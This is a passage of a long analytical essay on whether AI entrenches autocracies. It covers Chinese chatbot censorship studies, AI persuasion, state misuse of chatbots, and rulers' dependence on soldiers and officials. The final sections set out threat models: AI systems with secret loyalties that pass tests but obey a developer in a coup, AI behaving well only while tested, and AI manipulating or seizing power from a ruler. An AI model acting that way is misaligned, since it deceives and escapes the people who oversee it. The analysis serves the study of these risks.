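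### The case that AI solves the problem

People tell their friends things they would never tell a pollster. Amodei expects powerful AI to read and understand private messages, and a government with that ability would not have to rely on what people say in public.

In the past, no state could afford to hire enough people to read all its citizens' messages. Suppose a country of 1 billion people sends 100 billion short messages a day, each about 20 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A small model that costs 10 US cents per million tokens could read them all for $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent the equivalent of $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance" in 2019. Reading the messages would add less than 0.05% to that, though the police would still have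 to pay people to act on the results.

Automated systems already act on private messages in China. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, describes a user of WeChat, the country's main messaging app, who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The incident shows that the state has access to private chats, but it doesn't show that a machine understood the joke, since a simple list of banned phrases could have blocked it.

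There is some evidence of more capable systems. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples of sensitive content for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, called it clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use such models for repression. The dataset's exact origin remains unknown, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). The dataset is evidence of intent, but we can learn little from it about how well the system works.

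AI might also reduce the ruler's dependence on informants and local officials, who have reasons to distort what they report. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed two leading scholars of Chinese censorship, Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan. Roberts thinks AI could partly replace these intermediaries. Pan is less sure that governments will gain overall, because AI is also producing far more text for them to sort through.

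### The case that AI makes the problem worse

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued against Harari's view that AI might favour dictatorships. They say the data reaching an autocrat are bad for political reasons, which machine learning cannot remove. *Juking the Stats* describes how this happens with economic figures. Because full audits are expensive, rulers use statistics to judge officials, which gives the officials a reason to alter the figures.

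Farrell and his co-authors also expect errors to grow. If a system wrongly marks a district as disloyal, the police will look harder there and find more to report, which will seem to confirm the mark. As with mistaken arrests, few people in an autocracy can safely point out the error. Farrell later wrote that the article's claims were best regarded as plausible rather than established.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested the idea that repression makes people hide their views, so the data contain less of what an AI system needs to learn to recognise dissent. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

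As Farrell describes the experiment, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. This let him approximate how real censors train their systems, then compare how well such systems performed with different training data.

The systems became less accurate as the censorship and repression behind the data increased. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that accuracy dropped further in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Crises are also when censors most need the systems to work. Adding more censored data barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved it significantly.

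In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) discuss how free speech in democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression, and how text from censored countries can influence models built in democracies. Law doubts that foreign posts can fully repair a censor's system, because people on Weibo use slang and coded expressions that rarely appear abroad. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they do not give censors examples of this language.

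### Whether bad data would stop a model that reads private messages

Yang's experiment is about systems that learn to censor public posts. A ruler who wants to know how angry people are would use different data and perhaps a different kind of model, and both changes make the problem less severe.

People are probably more honest in private messages than in public posts, but only while they think nobody is reading. If a message disappears on its way to a colleague, both sender and recipient learn that somebody is. A ruler therefore has to choose between acting on what he reads and keeping the source useful. China's censors have revealed their monitoring by deleting jokes. A ruler could instead listen for years and act rarely, or act on pretexts that hide how he knew.

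Language models also depend less on examples from one country. Their initial training usually covers a large share of the internet, including accounts of protests in many countries. Censoring what a model says need not remove this knowledge. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took political requests that Chinese models often refuse and asked four of these models to judge whether each request involved organising other people. Three completed the task and correctly classified 95.2% of the requests that contained criticism but no organising. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused 62 of 432 classifications. These models could still make the distinction that a censor needs, at least for plainly worded requests. The experiment did not test newly invented slang.

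New slang should also be a smaller obstacle than it was. Yang's systems had to learn from many examples. With a language model, an official can explain a new code word in a sentence, although someone still has to notice the word first.

Even a model that perfectly interpreted what citizens write would only partly solve Kuran's problem. His two societies differ only in how one person would react if 10% of the population were already protesting. That person has probably never written down how she would react, and may not know. A ruler could use a model to learn that discontent is high, and then raise pensions or dismiss a hated governor. He would have much more trouble using it to predict whether the regime will fall next month or last another twenty years.

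The limit Yang found therefore seems serious for automatic censorship of public posts, especially in a crisis, but weaker for a government that quietly measures the national mood. Researchers outside the security services can hardly test the second case because they have no comparable collection of private messages.

Better information also helps only if the ruler hears and believes it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression raises the dictator's personal stakes, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. An AI adviser might be competent without having ambitions of its own, which would ease this trade-off. But the subordinates who build and adjust it would still fear him. Engineers whose careers depend on the adviser not criticising the leader's favourite policy are likely to make it endorse that policy.

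### China's rules for algorithms and chatbots

China is the best place to study how an autocracy controls the answers citizens get from AI models, because it has detailed rules and several of its companies build leading models. The government mostly leaves the censoring to these companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, sets requirements, inspects the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

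*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Companies must file key details and a self-assessment, and update the filing when the system changes. The first batch of registered algorithms, which the CAC published that August, included some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Rules for AI-generated video and speech followed.

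China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before releasing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

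A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 set a test for which questions a model refuses. Developers should prepare at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. They should prepare another 500 that it ought to answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Because the second set has to cover China's political system and history, a company can't comply by making its chatbot silent about politics. The chatbot has to give answers that the regulator will accept.

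The CAC has continued to tighten enforcement. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. Since September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The labels can protect people from fraud and also help the state trace who made a video.

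### What Chinese models refuse and leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events and people that the government is known to censor, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

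Models also gave answers that left out or replaced important facts. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Users may find it harder to recognise censorship in these answers than in a refusal.

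The models refused somewhat less often in English, but language mattered much less than country of origin. Censored training text should mainly affect answers in Chinese, so Pan and Xu think the data alone cannot explain the gap between countries. The Chinese models also refused much less often on the 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, though its academic origins may explain the difference. These results fit the view that companies restrict their models to satisfy the regulator, but the study is observational and does not prove it, and all the models except DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2023.

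Liu and colleagues tested newer models with a more revealing design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the share of English requests that each group of models refused.

| Models tested by Liu and colleagues | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
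|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two smaller open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the activity was the same. American models were also more cautious about China, perhaps because organising there is dangerous for the user, but they refused far less often.

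The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising people and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. The gap remained when the requests supported the government, with refusals of 53.7% for mobilisation and 23.6% for opinions. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors cared more about posts that could bring crowds together than about criticism. In Kuran's terms, such censorship keeps people below their thresholds by hiding from them that others would join.

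But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that these refusals deprive the ruler of information, because criticism can reveal corruption and failed policies. The loss may be smaller than they suggest, because companies can record the questions their chatbots refuse to answer. The state might therefore still learn what people wanted to know and who asked, though over time people will learn from the refusals not to ask.

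When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 20. Models more often evaded the request by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice, which they did in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates the censorship that Chinese users face.

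Their results give less support to the broad claim that Chinese models are distinctively political in what they refuse. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political topics than for others, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. The experiment that changed only place names is much stronger evidence.

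Russia's main models show a similar tendency. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals may only mean that the model did not recognise the person. Every country's models carry some political slant. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 public figures and found ideological differences between regions and among American models. But a slant that a company chooses differs from one that the law imposes, because users can legally avoid the company's slant by switching to a competitor.

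State control can also affect models abroad. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, conclude from Chinese state media that institutions can shape the text AI systems learn from and thereby influence systems they do not regulate.

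How much this helps the ruler depends on whether people have alternatives. Roberts compares today's chatbots to television when there were only a few channels, because China can block ChatGPT and most people will then use DeepSeek. China Media Project describes chatbots as a less visible form of information control, one that took shape while the authorities, after a filmed case of teenage bullying, were beating protesters and deleting posts. Pan counters that many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people with the skills can download the models and remove some of the political restrictions. That matters for determined dissidents, but probably not for most users.

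Censorship can also annoy people who have no interest in politics. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, disappeared.

### Propaganda and persuasion

AI can be used to change what citizens believe, as well as to keep information from them by refusing to answer. Amodei fears that a personal AI agent could eventually brainwash most people into its owner's ideology. Recent experiments make AI persuasion hard to dismiss altogether. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people in surveys can say they have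 changed their minds without giving anything up.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, measured how long such effects last. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. About 36% to 42% of the immediate change in attitudes remained after a month. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which is some evidence against the idea that an agent would become overwhelmingly persuasive by knowing its user well. But the models had only a few facts about each person, not years of private conversation.

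These experiments differ from lasting mass indoctrination in several ways. The participants agreed to talk and paid attention, and they usually discussed a single issue on which they had no strong commitment. They were talking to a researcher's chatbot, not a government they had reason to distrust. None of them had to keep a new belief while food prices rose and the police arrested a relative. Persuading someone to donate to a charity is also much easier than changing how they understand their society.

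Pan doubts that the experimental effects will survive outside the laboratory, because many sources compete there for people's limited attention. That is reassuring about elections in a democracy, but less so about an autocracy, whose ruler can silence competing sources. She also thinks that if people learned about the world through a small number of models, whoever controlled those models would have great influence. A state that made one assistant unavoidable at school and at work could also repeat its message every day, so it might not matter much if the effect faded by 60% a month.

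East Germany's history is some evidence that governments can't easily indoctrinate their citizens. Its government controlled schools and newspapers for forty years, and the population still abandoned it within weeks. Most East Germans could watch West German television, though, so the state never had a true monopoly on information. Roberts says research on targeted messages has not found large effects so far, but acknowledges that a small average effect could hide a large one on a few important people.

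Propaganda can work even when nobody believes it. If every chatbot and news feed describes a contented country, a citizen may remain unconvinced but still suppose that most others are content. That is enough to keep her at home, because her decision to protest depends partly on how many people she expects to join her. AI-generated accounts could cheaply strengthen this impression by imitating thousands of satisfied neighbours. The ruler would then need much less than the brainwashing Amodei imagines. But he would also worsen preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, and so increase the risk of a sudden collapse that he cannot foresee.

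### What AI companies have found on their own systems

Companies that run models can sometimes see officials and contractors using them. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts of apparently Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not show that it worked as they claimed. TechCrunch says OpenAI also caught Chinese entities smearing dissidents.

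OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user, apparently linked to a government body, had asked for help with a proposal for a system to warn of "high-risk" Uyghur travellers. The system would compare transport bookings with police records, which is similar to what the Golden Shield did with petitioners. OpenAI saw only the plan. The company said that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, but that total includes criminals and other users with no link to a state.

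In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. He later asked it to edit reports on what he called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts aimed at critics abroad. OpenAI found posts that matched parts of the reports, but few people had engaged with the posts.

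Anthropic reported in April 2025 on a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and also decided when each persona should like or share a post. The personas had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought the activity resembled state campaigns, without being able to confirm that a state was behind it. (Its better-known disclosure of November 2025 concerned state-linked hacking.)

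None of these reports measured whether anyone's opinion changed. Engagement is a poor substitute, since a threat may frighten a dissident into silence even if the dissident never clicks on it. States probably use AI more, and more skillfully, than the published cases suggest, because a careful security service will run an open model on its own computers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see it.

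Evidence from inside China suggests that imperfect AI systems can still be useful to a state. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, examined a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions often differed from those of human censors, but they concluded that its main strength was sorting information and building profiles of users on a large scale. People still make many of the final decisions. Law describes how AI scans the material first and human reviewers judge the ambiguous cases.

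## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on soldiers, officials and workers

Autocrats depend on censors to judge doubtful posts, guards to run the camps and engineers to keep the servers going, all of whom could stop work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence protects people even in dictatorships, because a totalitarian state needs humans in its security forces and the possibility of a coup or an uprising discourages the worst abuses. They fear that AI will take over so much of the work of armies, governments and economies that those in power will no longer need the population.

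How much harder it would be to remove an autocrat in that position depends both on what machines can do and on what usually brings dictators down.

### Why every ruler needs other people

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) sets out selectorate theory, an influential account of this dependence. The selectorate is everyone with at least a formal say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. It is roughly half the voters in a democracy, but may be a few thousand generals, party bosses and police chiefs in a dictatorship.

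The size of the coalition affects what the ruler spends money on. If he shares $1 billion among 1,000 supporters, each gets $1 million, which buys a lot of loyalty. If he needs 10 million supporters, each gets $100, and most would rather have a good hospital nearby. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out private rewards, while those with large ones tend to provide more public services.

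Loyalty also depends on how easily the ruler can replace a supporter. Suppose a general expects rewards worth *V* over the rest of his career, and a rival offers him a bribe *b* to change sides. Once in power, the rival can choose a new coalition, so the general's chance of having a place in it is about *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. In a simplified version of the theory, the bribe tempts him only if

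*b* > *V* × (1 − *W*/*S*).

If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can draw them from a million party members, a rival's bribe to a general has to make up for 99.9% of the general's future rewards. In a junta where the ruler needs 1,000 of 2,000 officers, the bribe has to make up for only half. A ruler is therefore safest when he needs few supporters and can draw them from a large pool.

AI could make the coalition smaller, in which case the theory predicts fewer public services. But AI could also shrink the pool of people from whom the coalition is drawn. If a ruler needs 150 engineers to run his machines and only 300 people in the country know how, each engineer knows that a rival would probably need his skills too, so the ruler would depend on fewer people but each could demand more.

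The theory is more useful for this kind of reasoning than for predicting what a particular dictator will do. In their 2008 paper "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival", Clarke and Stone found that much of the book's statistical support disappears after a proper adjustment for how democratic each country is.

Soldiers are the hardest supporters for a ruler to manage, because an army strong enough to protect him can also remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that a dictator who relies on the army to hold down the population has to give it weapons, money and influence that it can use against him. Svolik expects open military intervention to be most likely when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the ruler can manage without the army and keep it out of politics. If it is very large, he gives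 the generals what they want, so they have little reason to take over.

Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by refusing to shoot. *The February Revolution* (Hasegawa, 1981) describes how this happened in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. On 11 March 1917 a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators. Overnight the men decided not to fire again, and in the morning they killed their commander and set out to win over the neighbouring regiments. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined by evening, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

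A refusal that doesn't spread achieves much less. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army went without him, and he spent years in prison.

### Replacing soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, and the soldiers can refuse particular orders. The first restraint would not apply to machines, because they have no families among the population.

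Anyone seizing power has always needed many others to help or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three developments that could let a few people seize power without that support: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. The paper focuses mainly on people taking power, including elected leaders, but an autocrat could also use a loyal AI force to keep the power he has.

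To put down a protest without any soldiers, machines would have to find the protesters, reach them, decide when to use force, hold the streets and take prisoners. They would also have to keep themselves charged, armed and in repair. Current systems can find people by matching faces on camera, and they can do much of the work of reaching them, since drones can follow a crowd. They can also do some of the work of deciding when to use force. Many Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has chosen, so jamming the radio link does not protect the target. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare was not yet fully autonomous.

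Holding a city square and arresting a thousand people is much harder for robots than hitting a vehicle, and human crews still maintain them. But a ruler may not need to automate everything. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed in barracks. The 1917 mutiny in Petrograd began in one detachment. A few hundred armed drones under the tsar's control might have stopped it there, or enraged the rest of the garrison.

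### Replacing officials

Officials rarely mutiny, but they can lose files, warn a neighbour or falsely report that they have carried out an order. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers will find AI attractive partly because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or resist orders out of conviction.

A government can remove officials' discretion without advanced AI. From 2015 an Australian welfare scheme called Robodebt calculated people's supposed debts by averaging their yearly income, and sent out demands that no official had properly checked. The calculation was often wrong and had no legal basis. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme ended after legal challenges and public criticism, both of which an autocrat could suppress.

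Language models can take on work that is less routine, such as reading an appeal, comparing it with the rules and drafting a decision. But automating tasks is still far from being able to do without people. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei distinguishes between AI writing 90% of the lines of code, AI doing 90% of software engineers' tasks, and a 90% fall in demand for the engineers. He calls the first a very weak criterion and says it is very far from the last.

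If AI drafts nine in ten of a ministry's decisions but clerks still approve them, the clerks can still obstruct the ruler. If nobody approves them, he may depend only on the ten or twenty people who can change the system or turn it off. He would be rid of thousands of people who could obstruct him, but he would also lose the people most likely to notice the system's mistakes.

### Replacing workers and taxpayers

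A government that needs its people's work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that invested in their people to develop their economies and became democracies about two generations later.

Rulers' need for workers also limits repression. Repression discourages people from starting companies or sharing inconvenient research, and it drives talented people to leave. The political scientist Jennifer Lind, whom Tech Policy Press interviewed for *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China*, uses the term "smart authoritarianism" for the attempt to keep political control while limiting this economic damage. If AI could innovate in people's place, rulers would have less need for this compromise.

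Drago and Laine (2025) call the general danger *The Intelligence Curse*, after the resource curse that some economists see in oil states. As AI does more of the work, income moves from workers to the owners of chips, data centres and models. The state can tax those owners or take over their assets. Strikes then no longer threaten anything the state needs, and schools become an expense with little return. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to stop investing in the rest of the population because it no longer pays, even if nobody intends harm.

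The evidence that oil entrenches autocrats is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on resources made them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenues that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This suggests that AI would help rulers who can capture its profits much more than those who rent foreign models.

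*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) found that oil wealth helped autocracies survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocratic groups. It also increased military spending, which may have deterred coups. If AI revenue worked the same way, rulers would use it to keep the army loyal before they could do without the army.

Rulers' dependence on workers has changed less than their dependence on soldiers or officials. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and no government yet relies on AI profits for its revenue. Income tax figures alone understate the dependence. China got only about 8% of its tax revenue from personal income tax in 2023, but the companies that paid much of the rest could not have operated without workers. A ruler whose economy ran on AI would also depend on electricity,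 spare parts and advanced chips, and most autocracies would have to buy the chips abroad.

### How dictators and their regimes end

If AI removed rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials or workers, its effect on how long autocracies last would depend on how often these groups bring them down. That frequency differs for leaders and regimes. Mao's rule ended with his death, but the CCP still governs China.

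Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008:

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures leave out leaders who died naturally or stepped down under the regime's own rules, and they do not show how often the regime fell with the leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, found that fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. About half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

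The way regimes fall has also changed. According to *The Digital Dictators*, coups ended about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended about 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9% of collapses and mass movements for twice as many. Most of the other regimes fell through events such as lost elections, civil wars and foreign invasions.

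A dictator worried about his own future has most to gain from AI that keeps his colleagues loyal, while a ruling party concerned with staying in power may gain more from surveillance and censorship that hold back protests. But protests and elite disloyalty are hard to separate. Demonstrators in Petrograd would probably not have brought down the tsar if his soldiers had kept shooting.

### Succession

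Even a dictator whom nobody can overthrow will eventually die. If he names an heir, he creates a rival who has a reason to want him gone sooner. If he doesn't, nobody can promise his supporters rewards after his death, and they may look for a new patron while he is still alive. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to be deposed where the crown passed to the eldest son than under other rules of succession. An eldest son could usually wait for the throne, and everyone knew he would inherit it.

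Modern authoritarian regimes usually survive the death of a leader. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92% of cases. This is consistent with Caplan's argument, which mainly concerned whether a regime stays totalitarian. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death but did not stay totalitarian. Caplan thought a committed dictator could not reliably choose equally committed successors, because an ambitious reformer could hide his views until he had the job. He suggested that longer lifespans would make successions rarer, and that genetic screening might one day help a regime select for obedience.

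Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could remove the need for a faithful human successor. They assume AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and developers who can reliably give it the goals they choose. A ruler could then have an AI system trained to understand his aims in detail or, in principle, have his brain copied digitally. Later generations could put new questions to either one and get the answers the ruler would have given, rather than argue about what a written constitution means.

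Computers can also preserve such a system without the gradual change that affects human institutions. They can keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and restore any that have changed. Other AI systems with the same aims could run the police and the army, and check one another for signs that those aims were changing. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its founder's goals for millions of years if nothing outside it was strong enough to interfere.

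The argument shows how a political order might outlive everyone who wanted it, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. A machine that stored the dead ruler's wishes could only advise unless it also controlled enough force to make the living obey. The ruler would have to transfer that force during his life or arrange its transfer at his death, while his ministers and heirs had strong reasons to prevent it. If he had misdescribed his aims, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The argument also assumes that developers can reliably instil goals in AI, which some people think they cannot yet do.

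### How much longer a regime might last

A regime's half-life is the time after which it has an even chance of having fallen. If *h* is the yearly risk of collapse and stays constant, then

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*).

Suppose a regime has a 3% risk of losing power each year: 2% from insiders, 0.6% from a popular uprising and 0.4% from outside causes such as a lost war. Suppose also that AI cuts the risks from insiders and uprisings by 90% but doesn't affect the outside causes.

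| | Insiders | Uprising | Outside causes | Total yearly risk | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 3% | 23 years | 5% |
| AI cuts the first two by 90% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 0.66% | 105 years | 52% |
| AI removes the first two | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 173 years | 67% |

A person born under this regime would normally have a good chance of outliving it. With the help of AI, the regime would have a slightly better than even chance of lasting a century, but only about a one in 750 chance of lasting a thousand years.

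Without AI, outside causes account for 13% of the risk that the regime falls. With AI, the total risk is lower and outside causes account for 61% of it, so further improvements in the control of soldiers and citizens would add little to the regime's expected life. Even perfect control would leave the regime with a half-life of 173 years, and a ruler who wanted it to last much longer would have to reduce the threats from abroad.

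The 90% reduction is an assumption, and nobody has the data to estimate the true figure. The result also depends on how the original risk is divided. The example attributes two-thirds of it to insiders, which resembles Svolik's figures for leaders, but regimes have recently fallen to coups much less often. If half of the 3% came from causes that AI did not affect, the same 90% cut in the rest would give a half-life of only 42 years.

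The categories also overlap. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 to a coup by officers who were tired of fighting colonial wars, so AI that prevented coups would also have removed part of the risk from foreign problems. In 1989 the Soviet Union made clear that it would not send troops to save East Germany's government, which made an uprising there much less dangerous to join. AI might do less to prevent uprisings in a country that has just lost its protector.

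### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

The example also assumes that AI creates no new way for the regime to fall, but several writers think it would. Harari, whose 2018 essay suggested that AI might favour tyranny, argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have special reasons to fear it, because they govern by terror and a chatbot cannot be frightened. He thinks they will also struggle to train systems to handle official double meanings, such as when Russia's constitution promises free speech but the state jails people for using it.

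Harari's second argument is that an AI system could manipulate a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would have to deceive only one isolated, suspicious ruler rather than courts, legislators and newspapers. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and came to rely on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled what he heard. Harari imagines an AI system warning a dictator that his defence minister is planning a coup, and asking for permission to kill the minister. If the dictator agrees whenever the system asks, the system is in effect governing. If he refuses, he may be ignoring a real plot.

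The second argument is stronger than the first. Companies have already trained Chinese models to refuse most requests for help with political organising in China, and this did not require intimidation. But a dictator who has silenced everyone who might contradict his adviser has no good way to check the advice.

The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people through punishment and loyalty to the nation or party. Veitch argues that neither works on autonomous AI agents, which nobody can jail and can only simulate loyalty. Agents can also move across borders and copy themselves. He adds that AI will make many workers redundant and resentful in states whose claim to rule rests on economic growth.

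However, a ruler needs his machines to do what he wants reliably, including in situations that nobody tested, and they don't have to feel loyal to do that. Machines are in some ways easier to control than generals, because engineers can test an AI system thousands of times, examine its records and restore an earlier version. Veitch's point about punishment matters most if the system can anticipate the tests and behave well only while they last. His point about redundant workers assumes that they can still threaten the regime, but an automated security force would be meant to prevent that.

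A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to take power has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it, which makes it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. An established dictator who dismisses his officers faces the same difficulty, because they were also the people who could have disarmed a malfunctioning system. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect that politicians as well as citizens could lose control of important decisions.

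China's leaders seem aware of the danger. Axios reports that Xi wants AI that can transform the economy but is "never so powerful that it slips beyond the control of the Communist Party", in a passage quoted by PJ Media's *Hey, Xi — Good Luck Keeping AI on a Communist Leash* (2026). According to GZERO Media, Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, believes that AI could strengthen autocrats' hold on power, but that China may be dangerously overconfident in its ability to control the technology.

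How much the ruler gains depends on the size of this new risk. In the worked example, AI reduced the yearly risk of collapse from 3% to 0.66%. If there were also a 1% yearly risk that the AI would fail or turn on the regime, the regime's half-life would fall back to 41 years. At 2.34%, the ruler would have gained nothing. But an AI system that overthrew a dictator would not necessarily free his subjects, who could end up under something even harder to remove.

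### Rivals inside the regime

Even if AI were reliable, a ruler would still depend on the people who write its instructions, guard the data centres and hold the passwords. They could make it obey someone else, which would give them a power over the ruler similar to the Praetorian Guard's over Roman emperors. A plotter would also have far fewer people to persuade. A security chief who once needed the support of several divisions to seize power might need only one engineer and an hour's access to the system.

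Autocrats could use the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe, but could also be overthrown through them. A developer could build a drone fleet that obeyed the president in every test but obeyed the developer during a coup. So AI could lead to more successful coups while making rulers harder to overthrow by older methods. The 2% risk from insiders in the example might then rise.

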